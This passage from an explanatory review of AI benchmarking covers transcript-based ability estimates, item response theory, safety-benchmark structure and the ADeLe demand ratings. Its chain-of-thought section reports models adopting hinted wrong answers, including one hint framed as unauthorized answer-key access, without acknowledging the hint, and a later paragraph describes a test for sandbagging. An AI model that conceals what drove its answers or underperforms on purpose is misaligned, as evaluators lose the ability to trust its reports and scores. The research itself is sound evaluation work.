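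The replays are weaker evidence about why the models failed overall. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so ARC Prize analyzed separate runs set up to draw it out. The test software also made the games harder to learn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest actions once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

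ARC Prize had described GPT-5.5 as unable to commit to a theory of the game, but we would expect the same of any player that can't see its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize now reports results both with and without that reasoning preserved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this newer model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning.

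### Estimating ability from correct answers

If models reach the same correct answer in different ways, their transcripts should contain information that the score leaves out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this on items so easy that scores no longer separate strong models.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next. An item counted as easy if the three best older models all solved it. Each prediction method received only transcripts of easy items that the models had solved, plus the known abilities of the older models. It then predicted each new model's ability on the harder items, as estimated with item response theory. The table gives the average squared error for 16 new models across science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

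| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Assume the average ability of the older models | 1.37 |
| Have a judge model score each transcript separately | 1.01 |
| Turn each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its text | 1.01 |
| Measure simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| Have a judge model compare two transcripts at a time | 0.26 |

Only the paired comparisons clearly beat the first row overall. They reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3, but squaring exaggerates the improvement. The typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 on the ability scale, a factor of 2.3. The first row is also easy to beat, because new models are usually better than the average older one. By subject, the improvement was statistically clear in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

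The written reasoning contained much of the useful information. Hiding it more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science.

The method failed badly when the first reasoning models arrived in early 2025. In mathematics, judges calibrated on older models greatly underrated the new ones. The average squared error was 6.20 for reasoning models and 0.24 for ordinary models from the same period. The judges had apparently used a shortcut too, relying on signs that went with ability in older models but not in the new ones.

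### Do models admit what influenced their answers?

A chain of thought can be a useful clue to a model's ability even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. To check whether the chain of thought is accurate, researchers need to know what actually caused the answer. They can look inside the network, for example to compare a model's written explanation of its arithmetic with its internal computation. An easier method is to introduce a cause themselves and check whether it appears in the chain of thought.

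Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, without a hint and with various hints pointing to a wrong option. If a model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as the cause. A judge model then read the chain of thought and decided whether the tested model had acknowledged relying on the hint. As a check, Young also searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

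| What the hint claims about the wrong option | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by the judge | Acknowledged, by the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
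| It comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All** | **10,276** | **69.7%** | **82.6%** |

Between 17% and 30% of the chains of thought therefore failed to acknowledge the hint, depending on the procedure. The two procedures differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion, probably because models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the opinion as a reason for their answer. Models also differed widely in how often they acknowledged hints. By the judge's count, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash did so in 39.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%.

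These figures may not carry over to ordinary benchmark items, because Young's hints were blunt and subtler influences may be harder for a model to report. The figures may also overstate how often models leave out a hint that influenced them. Young ran each question only once with each hint, and almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer when the choice is close, so some models may have switched answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. In those cases, not mentioning the hint would be accurate.

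People who see only the final answer are even less likely to learn about the hint. A rough keyword search found signs of it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

### How far to trust a transcript

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that leaves out a hint is incomplete rather than false. They found that many chains of thought that fail the hint test count as faithful under other tests, including more than half in some models. Giving models more computation raised how often they mentioned hints, to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can influence the answer through the written steps even when the steps never mention it, so the steps can be part of what causes the answer.

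*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a faithful explanation must include every critical cause of the answer. The two papers disagree partly about what "faithful" means. The stricter standard seems right for interpreting benchmark scores, because if a model copies an answer from a hint and then writes a plausible derivation, a reader will credit it with work it didn't need to do.

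*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, notes that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model depends on it to do the task. The reasoning can also be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. DeepSeek-V3 probably relied on its written steps in the dictionary sums described earlier, since it did very badly without them. There is much less reason to trust the steps a model writes for an easy multiple-choice question.

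Transcripts are best at establishing what happened during a run, such as whether an agent looked up a fix online or where a puzzle solution went wrong. A statement in the transcript that the model used a hint is also fairly good evidence that the hint played a part, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it didn't. By the judge's count, Young's models switched to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 3,115 times, so a clean-looking derivation can't establish that a model worked out the answer itself.

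A claim about the cause of an answer needs an experiment, though a transcript can suggest which one to run. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt to test possible causes, and runs the model again. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this function:

`randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

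With the inputs 10 and 2, the function picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. When the system renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the names must have caused most of the errors.

The system usually runs 5 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour, at a total cost of one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured effect of each edit as reliable but warn that many of the explanations based on those effects are probably incomplete or partly wrong. The Gemma experiment shows that the names matter, but not whether the model skipped the arithmetic or did it and then based its answer on the names.

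## What do patterns of answers across many models and questions show?

The Gemma experiments explain one response at a time. Benchmarks also produce a much larger record, which is a grid with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Researchers can look for patterns in this grid without running the models again. Most use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams.

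### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is the formula Truong and colleagues used when looking for faulty items. The chance of a pass depends only on the gap between a model's ability and an item's difficulty:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of passing one of difficulty 2. If ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%.

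A program estimates all these numbers together, adjusting them until the formula gives the observed 1s and 0s the highest possible probability. An item that most models fail gets a high difficulty, but this number only summarizes how those models did and doesn't explain what makes the item hard.

The two-parameter version adds a number for discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of a pass rises with ability:

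P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

Here are two invented items, both of difficulty 1.

| Model's ability | Steep item (discrimination 3) | Flat item (discrimination 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 55% |

Passing the steep item is good evidence that a model's ability is above 1, but passing the flat item gives almost no information about ability. A flat curve is a reason to read the item, since *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. But a flat item may also be sound and test a different ability, as with the items Truong and colleagues flagged.

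Under the Rasch model, two models that pass the same number of items get the same ability estimate. When discrimination is included, passes on items with high discrimination count for more, so two models with equal scores can get different estimates, as *Position* (2025) points out.

Items that a model almost always passes, or almost always fails, reveal little about its ability. In the two-parameter version, the information an item provides is discrimination² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing. This is highest when P is 50%, and at 99% it is only 4% as high. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a Claude Opus and a Qwen Plus model that score 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA but differ by more than 20 points on a harder version. Hofmann and colleagues used the same principle to pick each model's next item based on its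 results so far. On MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, their method gave steadier results with a fiftieth of the items, and those results better predicted how models would rank on a related benchmark.

### Where one number fails

Both formulas assume that a model with higher ability has a better chance of passing each item. Luo and colleagues report an exception in Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no logic puzzles. One model, BgGPT, passed all 122 puzzles whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% were close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the correct answer to each puzzle perfectly predicted which of the two models would pass it.

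One solution is to give each model several abilities and each item a weight for each ability. With two abilities, the usual formula is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ − difficulty)))

The formula adds the two contributions, so enough of one ability can make up for a lack of the other. This is a strong assumption for an item that requires both abilities.

### What safety tests measure

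*BenchMIRT* (September 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), examines what benchmarks measure by modeling several abilities at once. It covers 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six meant to measure general reasoning and ten meant to measure safety. Ai2 didn't give its program these labels, but the program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety.

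The table shows how scores on five benchmarks correlate with the two dimensions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The direction of an extracted dimension is arbitrary. In Ai2's figures, the safety dimension evidently runs from safe to unsafe, so a negative number in the last column means safer models scored higher.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
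| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Not supplying dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ is usually grouped with safety tests, but models' scores on it follow their reasoning ability almost entirely. One item, about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias, but the model also has to keep track of who is who and answer from the evidence provided. A model that confuses the two people could fail even if it had no age bias.

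Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had already found that BBQ scores were correlated with mathematical reasoning scores across 29 older models. The correlation is well supported, but its cause is less certain. Developers of stronger models may also have trained them harder to avoid stereotypes. Researchers could test Ai2's explanation by rewriting the items so that the people in them can't be confused with each other. If the explanation is right, this should help weak reasoners most.

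WMDP contains questions about topics such as misusing biological agents or attacking computer systems, and a model scores well by refusing to answer or by not knowing the answer. More capable models tend to score worse, and the scores have no significant correlation with the safety dimension.

Some benchmarks also mix different kinds of items. Results on most HarmBench items follow the safety dimension, but results on its copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", follow it much less closely. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found, with a different set of models, that the correlations between HarmBench items don't fit a single underlying ability.

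Ai2 got the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis, but it always used the same 16 benchmarks. Ten of them test safety and six test reasoning, so it isn't surprising that the program found a safety dimension and a reasoning dimension. Ai2 acknowledges that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, all of them safety benchmarks. One factor, or underlying variable, explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three explained 77%. The team named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on another benchmark, so part of what looks like safety is a general tendency to refuse.

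The third factor may have the wrong name. The two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight that grade answers by searching for set phrases, so the factor could partly reflect this grading method.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for models that pass hard items but fail easy ones, which may be a sign of sandbagging. For only some kinds of request, they told models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated. The test flagged at least 80% of these cases, while also flagging 10% of ordinary models. If one model in 100 behaved this way, only about one flag in 13 would be correct. The test is useful for choosing which models to investigate, but a flag alone is weak evidence of sandbagging.

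### A map of models and items

Luo and colleagues, whose study appeared in November 2026, took a different approach. They used the marks of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks that includes Web of Lies. Each model and each item gets a point on a flat map, and the distance between a model and an item lowers the model's chance of passing:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty − distance)))

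A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly if the two are at the same point on the map, and a 27% chance if they are two units apart. The program places the points using only the marks. It puts items close together when the same models do better on them than expected from their overall ability. The axes have no meaning, because rotating the map doesn't change the distances.

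To interpret the map, the team coloured the items by task and by correct answer. In Web of Lies, the "Yes" items formed one cluster and the "No" items another. The team then checked whether each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task had the same correct answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, yes-or-no items scored 0.96 and items with letter answers scored 0.37.

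In the same data, a version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model passed 3,253 items, and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model passed 3,239. Despite these similar totals, one model passed and the other failed on 2,158 items, or 37%. Phi alone passed 1,086 of these, and DeepSeek alone passed the other 1,072.

Some differences between models depend on which option is correct. Two versions of Mistral 7B got almost the same score on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One did about 30 percentage points better when the correct answer was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C.

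The team's experiments suggest that this pattern has a more complicated cause than a preference for certain letters. The team gave 18 models 2,399 items from four benchmarks and scored the answers in two ways, using the same prompts. Items with the same correct option clustered more strongly when the program compared the probabilities of the letters than when it compared the full text of the options, so the scoring method caused part of the pattern. But when the team reassigned the letters and left the options in place, models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same letter only 19% of the time. Most choices therefore didn't follow the letter, though the models could have been following either an option's content or its position.

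Luo and colleagues also estimated how much each model gains or loses from doing better on items with particular answers. When they removed this effect from the scores, Phi fell from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th.

These large moves depend on the team's convention that each model's effects must average zero across 41 possible answers, counting every answer equally. Seventeen of these are numbers from one counting task, which has only 250 of the 5,761 items. If the effects had to average zero across items instead, removing them would not move any model. The new ranks are therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek is the better model. In the team's separate experiment, removing the effects of letters also made the ranking agree less with the ranking based on the options' text.

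The map improved predictions of marks the team had held back, even after the team accounted for the task and the correct answer. So the models differ in other ways that nobody has yet identified.

### Where an item separates weak models from strong ones

Luo and colleagues had only one mark for each model on each item. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested far fewer models but had each one answer every item 20 times. They ordered their six models by benchmark score and tracked how the pass rate changed from the weakest to the strongest.

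An item with pass rates of 0%, 0%, 10%, 90%, 100% and 100% across the six models has a narrow boundary between the third and fourth models. If the rates are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the boundary has the same midpoint but is four times as wide. Besides position and width, the team measured how well the answers supported the boundary, giving more weight to a large rise in the pass rate and to consistent answers from the models above it. They also tested whether stronger models did worse than weaker ones by more than chance would explain.

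On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, 62% of items showed no rise across six Qwen3 models. Those items can't help rank these models, though they might separate stronger ones.

The team repeated the analysis with two other sets of six models. The test for reversals should wrongly flag at most 5% of sound items. It flagged 48% to 58% of GPQA items, depending on the set of models, but only 4% to 8% of MATH items. For GSM8K, the share flagged ranged from 4% with Qwen2.5 models to 28% with models from several families.

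Hu and colleagues found faulty questions and grading among the flagged items, but they treat a flag only as a reason to review an item. GPQA's questions are difficult and have four options, so a weak model that guesses will pass 25% of the time, while a somewhat better model that always chooses the same wrong option will never pass. This could cause a sound item to be flagged, and some of GPQA's high flag rate may come from such items.

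### How many abilities are there?

Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of underlying variables that would account for the correlations between scores. Burnell and colleagues applied it to the scores of their 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which together explained 82% of the variation. One of the researchers had labelled each task with the main ability it seemed to need, and the team used these labels to name the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The names are interpretations, and some fit loosely. For example, two tasks meant to test deductive reasoning were only weakly related to the reasoning factor.

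*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single general factor that explained 75% of the variation. The two studies used different models and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither shows how many abilities language models have in general.

A general factor may partly reflect model size, because larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Kearns tested this on BBH tasks and found that removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the correlation.

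Kearns's results also show how much the number of factors depends on the statistical method. An ordinary analysis, which assumes that scores rise in a straight line with ability, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. An analysis that assumed an S-shaped curve instead produced two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 37%, even before Kearns included model size.

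The second dimension can be hard to name. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one dominant dimension in benchmark scores and apparently named the remaining variation after Anthropic's Claude models. That name describes which models have the trait but doesn't identify an ability.

A general factor also covers only the tests in the analysis. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a visual pattern test, and the models' scores barely correlated with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09). Ten models are too few to be confident, but the result suggests that a new test can reveal a difference that the old ones missed.

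The patterns depend just as much on which models are included. Developers tend to release the models that did well in their own tests, and public leaderboards contain many near-copies. Kearns describes a 2024 study that started with 3,862 models and kept only 591, partly to remove such copies. Samples of models are also small by the standards of human testing. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* and found that methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread.

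An item that happens to separate a small group of models perfectly will seem to discriminate between models much better than it does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues saw this problem in real data. They split their models into two halves and used one half to find the 25 items in each benchmark with the highest estimated discrimination. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding a statistical penalty for extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

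### From a pattern to a cause

These methods are good at locating differences. The Web of Lies marks show which items BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma fail. The obvious explanation is that one model always answers "Yes" and the other "No". The data contain only marks, so someone would have to read the answers to confirm this, and even then we wouldn't know why each model gives the same answer every time.

The statistics are much weaker as explanations. A dimension called "reasoning" summarizes which scores rise and fall together, so saying that a model failed because it scores low on that dimension mostly restates the pattern. The best causal evidence in this work came from an experiment in which Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed the scoring.

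The methods can also predict some results. Ai2's method correctly predicted 79% of the marks it had not been given, compared with 70% for a simpler method based on each model's average score on the benchmark. But other models had already answered those questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that item response theory can't predict results on a question left out of the original estimation. For a new question, someone has to judge from its content what it requires, for example with a rubric that defines the abilities in advance.

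## Can the demands of a task predict and explain the result?

Zhou and colleagues wrote rubrics of this kind and used them to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They call the rated collection ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A preprint appeared in 2025, and Nature published the final paper in April 2026. The idea is to put items and models on the same scales. If an item requires logical reasoning at level 4 and a model is only at level 2, we should expect the model to fail, and we would have a reason for the failure.

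### What the scales measure

There are 18 scales. Each runs from 0, for an item that makes no such demand, to 5+.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
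| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in other tests. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to finish the item. The team added these two scales because an item can be harder without requiring more of any ability. For example, an item with ten easy additions, all of which must be right to pass, is harder than an item with one, but the arithmetic is no more advanced.

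A separate score, unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the answer format. A question with four options gets 75 because a random guess fails 75% of the time.

A level should mean roughly the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could solve an item at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The team left a proper calibration to future work, and the rule doesn't fit their own example of the Sally–Anne test, which they suggest may be at level 4 for modelling other minds. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person being tested has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children can do this by about the age of five. The levels are therefore safer to read as an order from less to more demanding.

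*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a way to calibrate the levels using people's actual success rates on tests such as PISA, the international survey of school students. The method still relies on a language model to estimate how the rest of the world's population would do.

### A model as the rater

Rating 16,108 items on 18 scales takes almost 290,000 judgments, so the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make them. The instructions described every level of each scale and included three example items per level.

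To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 items for each scale, with three people rating each item, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. A score of 0.86 still leaves room for frequent disagreement, because by the index's standard formula, two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would score 0.83.

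The ratings are fairly stable, though. When the team shuffled the answer options of 200 questions, the agreement between GPT-4o's old and new ratings was 0.92. Ratings from DeepSeek-V3 predicted which items models would pass almost as well as GPT-4o's did, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4o's ratings work only because GPT-4o was one of the models being tested.

A newer model won't necessarily be a better rater. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' judgments with the known difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. All the models had trouble recognizing hard items, and GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as too easy. The paper warns that as models become more capable, they may treat most items as easy. The models were judging overall difficulty, and detailed rubrics may reduce the problem. Still, anyone who replaces GPT-4o as the rater should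 check the new ratings against people's.

### From pass rates to abilities

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the team calculates its pass rate at each level of that demand. A model might fail an item because of another demand, so they include only items on which no other demand has a higher level. They then fit an S-shaped curve to these pass rates. The curve falls as the demand rises, and the model's ability is the level at which it reaches 50%.

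For example, 3,785 items qualified for the curve showing how Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, handles demands for knowledge of natural science. The model passed 62% of them. Its ability was 4.3, so it should pass about half the items at level 4.3, more at lower levels and fewer at higher ones.

If someone added 500 copies of every level-5 item, the model's average score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its pass rate at each level wouldn't change. Ability estimated this way also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike in item response theory.

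But the choice of items still matters. If a model fails an item because several demands are high at once, the curve for each scale will depend on which demands tend to occur together in the collection. About a third of the items come from a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Some curves are also based on little data. Only 343 items qualified for modelling other minds, 13 of them at level 5.

Several models have estimated abilities above 5, even though the scales stop at 5+. These estimates depend partly on the team's assumption that every model's pass rate falls to zero by level 20.

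The team measured 15 models from three families: OpenAI's models from Babbage-002 to o1, Meta's Llama 3 models, and small Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models generally had more knowledge. Reasoning models did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, on identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, on modelling other minds.

### Comparing a model with an item

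The 2025 preprint gives a simple example with four abilities. A model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues predict that the model will fail because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4.

The supplement to the Nature paper has a formula for turning such comparisons into a forecast. The first step is to subtract each demand from the corresponding ability and apply the logistic function to the difference, as the Rasch model does with ability and difficulty.

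| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of meeting the demand | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The forecast depends heavily on how we combine these four numbers. If the weakest ability decides the result, the model has a 12% chance of passing. If the model has to meet four independent demands, we multiply the numbers and get 7%. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of that product, gives 52%, and the ordinary average gives 67%.

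The team explains the result by saying that the second ability is too low, which assumes that the model's other strengths can't make up for it. But of the three kinds of average the team tested on real results, the one that best separated passes from failures lies between the geometric mean and the ordinary average. In this example, that average makes a pass more likely than a failure, at 57%. With all 18 scales, the forecast would be even higher if the model easily met the other 14 demands.

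A formula can still be useful if its percentages are wrong, because it may rank items well. But the simple explanation in the example and the formula that worked best treat a weak ability differently. The supplement doesn't report results for a rule that uses only the weakest ability.

### How good are the predictions?

The team's main predictor is a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The team trained one forest for each model, using each item's 18 demand ratings, its unguessability, and whether the model had passed it. The forest then estimated the model's chance of passing other items. Because the forest doesn't use the ability profiles, its success is evidence that the ratings are useful, but not that the profiles are accurate.

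The team measured success mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we pick at random one item the model passed and one it failed, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the passed item the higher chance of success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Suppose a predictor estimates the model's chance of passing at 90% and 60% for two items the model passed, and at 70% and 55% for two it failed. The predictor gives the passed item the higher chance in three of the four possible pairs of a passed and a failed item, so its AUROC is 0.75. But if every chance above 50% counts as a predicted pass, all four items are predicted passes, and the accuracy is only 50%.

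The team tested the predictors on unseen items from tasks in the training data, on held-out tasks, and on held-out benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC for the 15 models, weighted toward those that passed more items.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand ratings and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The question's text, read by a Llama model trained for the purpose | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
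| The question's text, reduced to an average of word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Everything except those three | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings predicted results no better than the specially trained Llama model. But once the ratings existed, training the random forest took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for Llama. The ratings predicted better than Llama on new tasks, and their lead was larger on new benchmarks. Their forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that models tended to pass about 70% of the items they were given a 70% chance of passing. The average calibration error was about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

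The fourth row is a tougher comparison, in which GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5 without a rubric. This single rating predicted results on new benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.70, only 0.05 below the full set of ratings. For two of the reasoning models, the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it did slightly better than the full set. Much of what the method can predict about a new benchmark therefore seems to come from a general sense of how hard the questions are. The 18 scales add a little accuracy and, unlike a single difficulty rating, give some indication of what makes a question hard.

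The predictions also give little reason to think that models have 18 separate abilities. Predictions from six of the inputs, led by the scale for knowing what one knows, scored 0.742 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.747 for the full set.

### Difficulty that has nothing to do with reasoning or knowledge

Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone reached 0.74 on familiar tasks, although they are not supposed to measure reasoning or subject knowledge. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that many benchmarks don't measure what their builders claim. A model might pass one item because it is well known or has few options, and fail another because it is long.

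This is probably part of the explanation, but harder problems also tend to be longer and less familiar. In this collection, atypicality and volume are strongly correlated with many of the other demands, so they may predict failure partly because they are proxies for difficult reasoning. The last row of the table supports this, since leaving out all three lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the other scales contain most of the same information. On new benchmarks, using the three alone gave an AUROC of only 0.64.

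Atypicality is also a weak measure of contamination. GPT-4o rated how familiar each item looked, but nobody checked whether the items were in the tested models' training data. The team inferred high contamination for items from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, because their atypicality was low. GPT-4o passed 98.3% of these items, but that may be because they were easy. Testing whether the model can complete the items from memory would give much better evidence.

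### Where the 88% comes from

Microsoft's blog post about the research, *ADeLe*, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is almost certainly an AUROC rather than an accuracy. In the paper, the AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B. On new tasks, it was 0.852 and 0.843, respectively.

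An AUROC of 0.88 means that in 88% of pairs made up of one item the model passed and one it failed, the method gives the passed item the higher chance of success. This is different from 88% accuracy, which would mean that the method correctly predicts 88% of results. Accuracy can be high even when the predictions don't distinguish the items a model will pass from those it will fail. OpenAI's o1 passed 84.3% of the items, so predicting a pass every time would be 84.3% accurate.

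### Why one model seems both able and unable to reason

The demand ratings are more useful for explaining why benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning give such different results. The next table shows the scores of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. OlymMATH is a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems divided into an easy part and a hard part.

| Benchmark | Score | Main demands |
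|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Reasoning at levels 0 to 2 |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Reasoning mostly at level 3, sometimes 4 |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Expert scientific knowledge, with reasoning around level 3 |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning mostly at level 4, sometimes 5 |

Given these ratings, it seems more useful to ask how demanding the reasoning can get before the model starts to fail than to ask whether it can reason at all. Someone who saw only the first row might conclude that it can, and might conclude the opposite from the last row alone. GPQA also seems to be a poor benchmark for measuring this limit, since a model can fail its items because it doesn't know enough chemistry.

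The supplement applies the same analysis to claims about reasoning. Researchers have often cited high scores on GSM8K, or on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, as evidence that models can reason. SVAMP's reasoning demands are mostly around level 1. MATH-500 is mostly at levels 2 and 3, so a high score there is evidence of moderate reasoning combined with mathematical knowledge.

The evidence for claims that models can't reason is more mixed. The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad has six problems that require full proofs, and GPT-4o rated their reasoning demands at levels 4 and 5. Low scores on these problems are reasonable evidence of a limit on reasoning, though six problems is a small sample. RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, has one version with numerical answers and one with proofs. The RIMO paper attributes lower scores on the proofs to weak mathematical reasoning, but the proofs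 also required much more verbal expression and were graded differently.

The team attributes the models' collapse on Apple's puzzles mainly to volume, since larger puzzles need longer solutions while the reasoning demands stay at about levels 2 to 4. This fits the evidence that small errors accumulate, but a high volume rating doesn't identify which moves went wrong or why.

This analysis makes sense of the contradictory claims, but it came after the scores were known. It can be checked against the Qwen model's estimated abilities, which were 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning, and 4.2 for learning and abstraction. If an OlymMATH Hard item demands level 4 of each, the logistic function gives chances of success of 62%, 57% and 55%. Even if every item demanded level 5, the chances would be 38%, 33% and 31%. The model actually scored 13.3%, lower than any of these.

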